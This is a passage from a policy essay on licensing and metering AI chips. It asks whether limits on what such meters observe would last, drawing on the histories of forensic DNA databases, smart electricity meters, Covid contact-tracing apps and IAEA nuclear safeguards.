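The Chip Security Act would help officials find a diverted chip but would not let them switch it off. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027. Infobae reports that the bill would require licences to operate advanced processors, and that each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting.

Foster's proposal might make limits on observation easier to undo, even though an operating licence needs no information about the workload. Petrie and Aarne describe a licence that specifies the oldest firmware version a chip may run. If the chip has an older version, the guarantee processor stops it from working until the owner updates the firmware.

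Suppose a data centre's meters report one total a day, and the regulator approves new firmware that reports every second. Without licences, the owner could keep the old version and argue about it in court. If the chips need a new licence every three months, the regulator can require the new firmware as a condition of the next licence. Any chip without it will stop working when its current licence expires.

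To make frequent renewals less of a burden, Petrie and Aarne suggest *data diodes*, devices that let data travel in only one direction. A regulator could use them to send licences every day without letting the owner's secrets leak out through the licence channel. But daily licences would cut the time the owner had to challenge a new version from three months to a day.

A licensing law could guard against this by listing the permitted readings and setting a minimum reporting interval. It could also bar the regulator from refusing a licence because an owner had rejected firmware that collected more data. Owners would then have to install security fixes but could decline updates that widened observation, provided the manufacturer released the two separately.

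## What happened to other systems built to observe little

No government has yet operated an aggregate-only chip meter, so nobody knows how long its limits would last. Some older systems also collected very little about the people or states they covered, and officials later wanted more from them, as they did from the pen register. Four are well documented: forensic DNA databases, household electricity meters, contact tracing during the Covid-19 pandemic, and inspections of nuclear material. This section describes what each system could not observe, what officials later wanted from it, which of those demands the limit stopped, and how officials got what they wanted by other means.

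### DNA profiles with few markers

American police laboratories store DNA profiles in CODIS, the FBI's network of databases. A profile records only the lengths of repeated sequences at 20 places in a person's DNA, called *markers* (13 until 2017). These lengths vary so much between people that a full profile can identify almost anyone. The FBI chose markers with no known connection to health or appearance, so a profile was supposed to identify a person, as a fingerprint does, and reveal nothing else.

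Congress authorized a national DNA database in 1994 for people convicted of crimes. Under a 2000 law, federal agencies began taking DNA from people convicted of certain serious offences, and a 2004 law extended this to every federal felony. Since 2006, agencies have also been allowed to take DNA from people they have only arrested. Many states made similar changes.

The narrow design helped to justify this growth. In *Maryland v. King* (2013), the Supreme Court voted five to four to uphold collecting DNA from people arrested for serious crimes, partly because the markers did not reveal genetic traits. An official who wanted to lower the reporting threshold for chip meters could similarly argue that small companies have little to fear from a device that only counts operations.

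Police also found a new use for the profiles they already had. Close relatives share more marker lengths than strangers do, so a near match can suggest that the person who left DNA at a crime scene is a parent, child or sibling of someone in the database. Family searching can therefore lead police to people who have never been arrested, even though the profiles contain no more markers than before. In 2010, Los Angeles police identified Lonnie Franklin, the serial killer nicknamed the Grim Sleeper, after a family search led them to his son. The FBI does not search the national database for relatives and Maryland prohibits the practice, but several states allow it.

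The profiles also contained more information than their designers had assumed. Algee-Hewitt, Edge and colleagues found that the forensic markers carry about as much information on ancestry as randomly chosen sets of markers (*Individual Identifiability Predicts Population Identifiability in Forensic Microsatellite Markers*, 2016).

A more serious possibility was that someone could link a forensic profile to a medical or genealogical record. Those records usually consist of SNPs, single letters of DNA that differ between people. According to Stanford News' *Genetic patterns could aid scientists and police, but raise privacy concerns*, people who held such records had argued that linking them to police records would be very difficult because the two use different markers.

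*Linkage disequilibrium matches forensic genetic records to disjoint genomic marker sets* (Edge, Algee-Hewitt and colleagues, 2017) showed that this was wrong. People inherit DNA in long stretches, so particular letters near a forensic marker tend to accompany particular lengths of that marker. For example, most people with a certain letter might have 12 repeats at the marker, while most people without it have nine. Edge and colleagues learned these associations from people for whom they had both kinds of data. They then used other people's SNPs to estimate their forensic markers, and looked for the forensic profile that best fitted each estimate.

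The study used data from 872 people, each with 642,563 SNPs and 13 forensic markers. The method matched 90% to 98% of the forensic profiles to the right SNP record, although the two had no markers in common. With about 30 forensic markers, it matched 99% to 100%.

These tests were small compared with a national database. They used three-quarters of the sample to learn the associations, leaving about 218 people to match. *Toward minimal SNP sets for record-matching with CODIS STR profiles* (Gjorgjieva and Rosenberg, 2025) used data on 2,504 people and matched 626 at a time. In its strictest test, a correct pair counted as a match only if it scored higher than every incorrect pair. With 18 forensic markers and only 900 well-chosen SNPs, the method typically still found 99% of the pairs, although some trials did noticeably worse.

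Such a test has 626 × 625 = 391,250 incorrect pairs. Searching for one person among 20 million profiles would produce about 50 times as many, so coincidental matches would be more likely. The linking method therefore might not pick out one person from all of CODIS, but it could be strong evidence when police already have a short list of suspects. *Statistical Detection of Relatives Typed with Disjoint Forensic and Biomedical Loci* (Kim, Edge and colleagues, 2018) found that the method can often detect close relatives as well.

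In Surden's terms, this protection was latent. Profiles that laboratories made in the 1990s became more revealing in 2017 because of a statistical method.

The method may also make it easier to replace the narrow design. SNPs are easier than the current markers to read from small or damaged samples, but a laboratory that switched to them could not search the millions of profiles already on file. Gjorgjieva and Rosenberg developed their small sets of SNPs partly to solve this problem. Linking SNP profiles to the old records weakens a reason for keeping the current markers.

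Detectives who wanted more information than the markers provided could often get it by retesting the original sample, without waiting for better statistics. In the Golden State Killer case, California investigators had a laboratory make a far more detailed profile from stored crime-scene DNA. They uploaded it to GEDmatch, a genealogy website, and found distant relatives of the killer, which would have been impossible with the 20 markers alone. They arrested Joseph DeAngelo in 2018.

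Many American laboratories also keep the samples they take from offenders, and each sample contains the person's whole genome. Police in England and Wales must destroy such samples within six months, so a later government there could not go back to them for more detail. Similarly, a chip law that requires developers to keep their training data for years in case of an audit would leave the content available to a later government, even though the meter never recorded it.

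### Electricity meters from monthly to hourly readings

Old household electricity meters recorded only the total energy used, and someone read them perhaps once a month. The readings could not show which appliances people owned or when they were at home. Smart meters measure the same quantity but typically report it every 5, 15 or 30 minutes, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group. Utilities wanted frequent readings for billing and for managing the grid.

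Readings reveal far more at even shorter intervals. *Multimedia Content Identification Through Smart Meter Power Usage Profiles* (Greveler, Glösekötter and colleagues, 2012) found that a reading every two seconds could show what a television was playing. Many televisions use more power for a bright scene than for a dark one, so each film produces its own pattern. Five minutes of viewing could be enough to identify a film if no other appliance interfered much. Greveler, Justus and Löhr (2012) used a certified meter of a kind then in use, so the result did not require special laboratory equipment.

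*Identification of TV Channel Watching from Smart Meter Data Using Energy Disaggregation* (2020) describes a later test that used readings for a whole house. The best method identified the correct channel out of 20 in 93.6% of cases. Both experiments matched readings against known programmes, so neither method could reveal what was in a home video that nobody else had seen.

A 15-minute total combines 450 two-second readings into one number, so the pattern of bright and dark scenes disappears. The interval also mattered in court. Naperville, Illinois, began recording residents' electricity use every 15 minutes and keeping the data for up to three years, and a residents' group sued. In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that collecting the readings was a search under the Fourth Amendment because they could reveal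 what people did inside their homes. But it found the search reasonable, since the city collected the data to run its electricity supply and not to investigate crime.

The court warned that it might decide differently if a city took readings more often or gave the police easier access to them. Smart Cities Dive noted that the decision depended partly on the 15-minute interval, so a utility that wanted readings every two seconds could not assume that the ruling would cover them.

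However, Kerr (2018), in *Public Utility's Recording of Home Energy Consumption Every 15 Minutes*, pointed out that collecting the readings might stop counting as a search once smart meters came into general public use. The Supreme Court introduced the "general public use" test in *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), a case in which federal agents pointed a heat camera at a house. Residents could therefore lose constitutional protection because the meters had become common, without any new law or change to the meters.

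Police in Sacramento were meanwhile using electricity data to find people growing cannabis. Indoor growers need powerful lamps that use a lot of electricity at regular hours. Several times a year, police asked the Sacramento Municipal Utility District (SMUD), the city's publicly owned electricity company, to search the records of all 650,000 customers. According to EFF, which represented customers in a lawsuit against SMUD, the company picked out those with high monthly use and then checked their hourly readings for suspicious patterns. SMUD gave police more than 33,000 tips over more than a decade.

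The first step needed only a monthly total, which old meters could have supplied. The agents in *Kyllo*, who were also looking for cannabis, had used electricity bills as well as the heat camera. Police can learn little about most of what happens in a house from a total, but they can use it to find any activity that takes an unusual amount of power. Hourly readings then gave Sacramento's police a better way to choose among the heavy users.

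The readings still could not prove that anyone was growing cannabis, so officers went to people's homes. In an account published by EFF, Alfonso Nguyen, one of the customers who sued, says that a sheriff's deputy pushed his wheelchair aside and searched his house without a warrant. He says that on a second visit, deputies accused him of growing cannabis and told him that SMUD had reported his high electricity use. Nguyen says nobody in his home had ever grown it. A company wrongly flagged by a chip meter would usually have its lawyers present during such a visit.

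California law already prohibited SMUD from sharing customers' usage data with police except for an ongoing investigation. SMUD drafted a request form preprinted with the words "ongoing investigation", so officers could claim the exception by filling it in. In November 2025, Judge Shelleyanne Chang ruled that repeated requests for data on whole zip codes, without evidence of a particular crime, were not an investigation. Sacramento County Superior Court's *Judgment Granting in Part and Denying in Part Peremptory Writ of Mandate* (2026), dated 8 January, ordered SMUD to stop giving police data by zip code outside an ongoing investigation.

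The customers won only part of their case, because Chang rejected their claim under California's constitution and their claims against the city and its police chief. Police can still get usage data for a real investigation, and SMUD's meters record as much as before.

The law therefore worked, but slowly. In EFF's *Motion for Attorney's Fees and Costs* (2026), the customers' lawyers said the case had taken more than four years and involved nearly 100,000 pages of documents. They had to get some evidence from other local governments because SMUD had not kept much of its correspondence with police. A chip law could make such a practice easier to discover by requiring the regulator to keep and publish a log of every request for meter data.

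### Two designs for contact tracing

In 2020, Singapore's government released a system for finding people who had been near someone with Covid-19, and Apple and Google jointly released another. Both used Bluetooth, a short-range radio, to record which phones were near each other, and neither recorded location. They differed in who could turn the records into names, which makes them the closest available comparison between a limited design and a less limited one.

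Singapore's app, TraceTogether, worked roughly as follows:

1. The health ministry gave each phone a supply of temporary codes and kept the key that linked the codes to phone numbers.
2. Phones that came close to each other exchanged codes and stored them for 25 days.
3. A user who tested positive uploaded the stored codes to the ministry.
4. The ministry used its key to identify the user's contacts, and called them.

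In the Apple–Google system, each phone generated its own random codes. A user who tested positive could publish the codes their phone had recently sent out. Every other phone downloaded those codes, compared them with the ones it had received, and warned its owner of any match. No ministry or company received a list of anyone's contacts, and nobody held a key that could turn the codes into names.

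On 10 May 2020, someone stabbed a jogger to death near a bus stop in Singapore, and the police asked for TraceTogether data for their investigation. They got nothing useful because the suspect did not have the app on his phone, according to Mothership (2021). On 8 June, Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister responsible for the technology, promised that the data would be "purely for contact tracing, period", as MustShareNews later reported.

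The promise had no legal effect. In January 2021, Tan told Parliament that police could obtain TraceTogether data under the Criminal Procedure Code (Tan, 2021, *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*). Balakrishnan said the next day that he had misspoken and had not thought of the code. Asia Law Network's *Why is everyone suddenly buzzing about TraceTogether?* explains that the code lets police demand any computer data they consider "necessary or desirable" for an investigation. This general power covered the records as soon as they existed, so nobody had to widen a law or alter the app.

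After a public outcry, the government admitted its error in a 2021 statement, *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions*, from MDDI, the ministry now responsible for digital policy. In February, Parliament limited police use of the data to serious offences such as murder and terrorism. Shanmugam later said in *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Use of TraceTogether Data* that police had still asked for the data only once.

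Under the Apple–Google system, the same police order to a health ministry would have produced no list of contacts. Police could have seized a suspect's phone, but the codes it had received would not have been enough to identify anyone. If they also had the other person's phone and enough technical skill, they might have been able to confirm that the two people had met in the previous two weeks.

Health officials put more pressure on the Apple–Google design than police did. The British government first built its own app with a central database and tested it on the Isle of Wight in May 2020. Because Apple restricts what apps can do with Bluetooth in the background, that app detected only 4% of nearby iPhones. The government abandoned it in June and adopted the Apple–Google system. In April 2021, it tried to release an update that asked infected users in England and Wales to share a list of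 places they had visited. Apple and Google blocked the update because their terms prohibited apps from collecting location data.

The limit held in both cases because the two companies that controlled the software on nearly every phone refused to allow wider access. They could have released a version that allowed it, and neither voters nor courts had chosen them to make that decision. A chipmaker that holds the signing key for a meter's firmware would have similar power.

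A system built to observe little can also leak data by mistake. In April 2021, researchers at the privacy company AppCensus reported that Android phones were writing the contact codes to a system log that some preinstalled apps could read. Google then issued a fix.

German police used a different app to get information that the country's official contact-tracing app, which used the Apple–Google system, did not record. Many restaurants checked guests in with Luca, a commercial app that collected names and phone numbers. Luca encrypted its guest lists so that nobody could read them unless the restaurant and the local health office both cooperated. Late in 2021, police in Mainz were looking for witnesses to a man's fatal fall outside a restaurant. The health office requested the list as if a guest had been infected, the restaurant agreed, and police received the details of 21 people. German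 law prohibited this use of the data, and the prosecutors later apologized.

Luca had two safeguards that some designers also want for chip meters: a legal restriction and a requirement that more than one party approve access. Both failed because the people involved wanted to help with a request that seemed reasonable. The Apple–Google app had no guest list, so people with the same good intentions could not have given anyone access to one.

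The difference in design clearly affected what data officials could obtain. But the comparison is not a controlled experiment, because Singapore and Germany have different police forces and laws. One request in Singapore is also too few to show how often police would have wanted the data.

An aggregate-only chip meter could resemble either system. If it sent signed totals to a regulator with a register of chip owners, it would create a central record that general investigative powers might cover, as in Singapore. A bandwidth limit that chips enforced among themselves, without reporting to anyone, would be more like the Apple–Google system. The two designs would differ in this way even if their sensors read equally little. A law could reduce this difference by exempting meter reports from other agencies' powers to demand data, which Singapore's government had not done when it made its promise.

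### Nuclear safeguards

In the other cases, a government controlled the system within its own country. Under nuclear safeguards, states instead accept inspections by an international body, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), to show that they are not using civilian nuclear material to make weapons.

Most of these inspections follow a model agreement from the early 1970s, known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. Under it, the IAEA is to require "only the minimum amount of information and data" consistent with its responsibilities. Countries with large civilian nuclear industries, such as West Germany and Japan, feared that inspectors would interrupt production or learn commercial secrets. The agreement therefore limits routine inspections to agreed "strategic points" in each facility.

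The system works mainly by accounting. A state declares how much nuclear material it has and where, and inspectors check whether enough is missing to matter for a weapon, such as eight kilograms of plutonium. In principle, the inspectors do not need to understand a factory's manufacturing process, just as a chip meter would not need to read a model.

Iraq accepted these inspections, and inspectors regularly found its declared material in order. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council gave inspectors much wider access, and they discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a site inspectors had visited for years, in buildings their routine inspections did not cover.

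Iraq's nuclear material accounts had been a poor guide to whether it was trying to build a bomb. This created demand for better evidence, much as weak compute thresholds might create demand to examine workloads. The minimum-information rule was only one reason for the failure. INFCIRC/153 also allowed "special inspections" elsewhere, but the IAEA had never used them to search for undeclared sites, which would have required some indication of where to look.

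The IAEA then began to rely more on intelligence from governments and on better laboratory analysis. In 1992, its tests on samples from North Korea suggested the country had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. The IAEA asked for a special inspection of two other sites in February 1993. North Korea refused, and in March it announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA had a legal right to wider access but could not enforce it.

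In May 1997, the IAEA's governing board approved a model Additional Protocol, which widens what inspectors can learn. States that accept it must report on uranium mines, research connected with nuclear fuel, and the manufacture of certain equipment. They must also admit inspectors at short notice to any building on a nuclear site, and let them collect dust and other samples that may show traces of undeclared work. The protocol also limits disclosure in part, by letting a state cover sensitive equipment or restrict access to it as long as inspectors can still answer their question.

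The protocol applies only to states that agree to it, and more than 140 have. Iran signed it in 2003 but never ratified it. It applied the protocol for two periods, the second ending in February 2021. Half a century after the model agreement, the older limits still mostly apply to states outside the protocol.

This limit has lasted longer than many technical ones, even though it consists only of words. The IAEA cannot change its agreement with a state unless the state consents, whereas a government can repeal a promise to its own citizens. A treaty on chip meters could protect the governments that signed it in the same way, but it would not protect a company or researcher whose own government wanted more information.

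The rule that protected German factories lasted, but it made it easier for Iraq to hide a weapons programme. Countries also sometimes agree to wider inspection under pressure. The United States would not supply nuclear equipment to the United Arab Emirates until that country had brought the Additional Protocol into force. A country that needs American accelerators might feel similar pressure to accept a meter that observes more.

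### How far the cases apply to chips

These cases show ways in which a limit on observation can fail or hold, but not how often such limits fail or how likely each way is for a chip meter. The cases are well documented largely because of events such as a lawsuit, a scandal in Parliament or the discovery of a secret weapons programme. A system that stayed narrow for thirty years without dispute would leave much less evidence, and nobody has counted such systems.

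The owners of AI chips also differ from the people in a DNA database or a utility's records, who are mostly private individuals. Few of those people could pay for a four-year lawsuit. Large AI companies have lawyers and political influence, so they could much sooner challenge any expansion of what the meters observe. But they also need export licences and government contracts, which may make some of them reluctant to try.

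The number of owners matters too. Sacramento's police could not have visited 650,000 households, so they used the readings to choose which ones to visit. A government can send inspectors or legal demands to every company that trains the largest models, so it would depend less on the meter to choose among them. A small firm that rents a few hundred chips is in a position closer to a household's.

AI chips wear out or become outdated much faster than most of the systems described here. The original 13 DNA markers remained the national standard for nearly two decades, partly because changing them would have made old profiles less useful. A new generation of chips does not have to preserve the old meter's readings, so a limit built into the circuitry may disappear sooner. The same turnover would also let a later government replace a meter that observed too much.

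| System | What it could not observe | What officials later wanted | What the limit stopped | How they met the demand otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forensic DNA | Most of the genome | Profiles of arrestees, relatives of suspects, more detail about unknown offenders | Direct reading of the rest of the genome from a profile, but not wider collection or family searching | New tests on stored samples, genealogy websites |
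| Electricity meters | Individual appliances and, with old meters, the time of use | Signs of cannabis growing | Proof of what the electricity was for, but not searches for heavy users | Hourly readings, visits to homes |
| Contact tracing | Location in both systems; names of contacts only in the Apple–Google system | Evidence for police, places visited by infected people | In the Apple–Google system, a central list of contacts; in Singapore, no police request for existing data | In Germany, guest lists from another app |
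| Nuclear safeguards | Most activity away from declared material and agreed inspection points | Evidence of secret weapons programmes | Routine access to undeclared work, including Iraq's | Security Council powers, intelligence, better analysis of samples, the Additional Protocol where states agreed |
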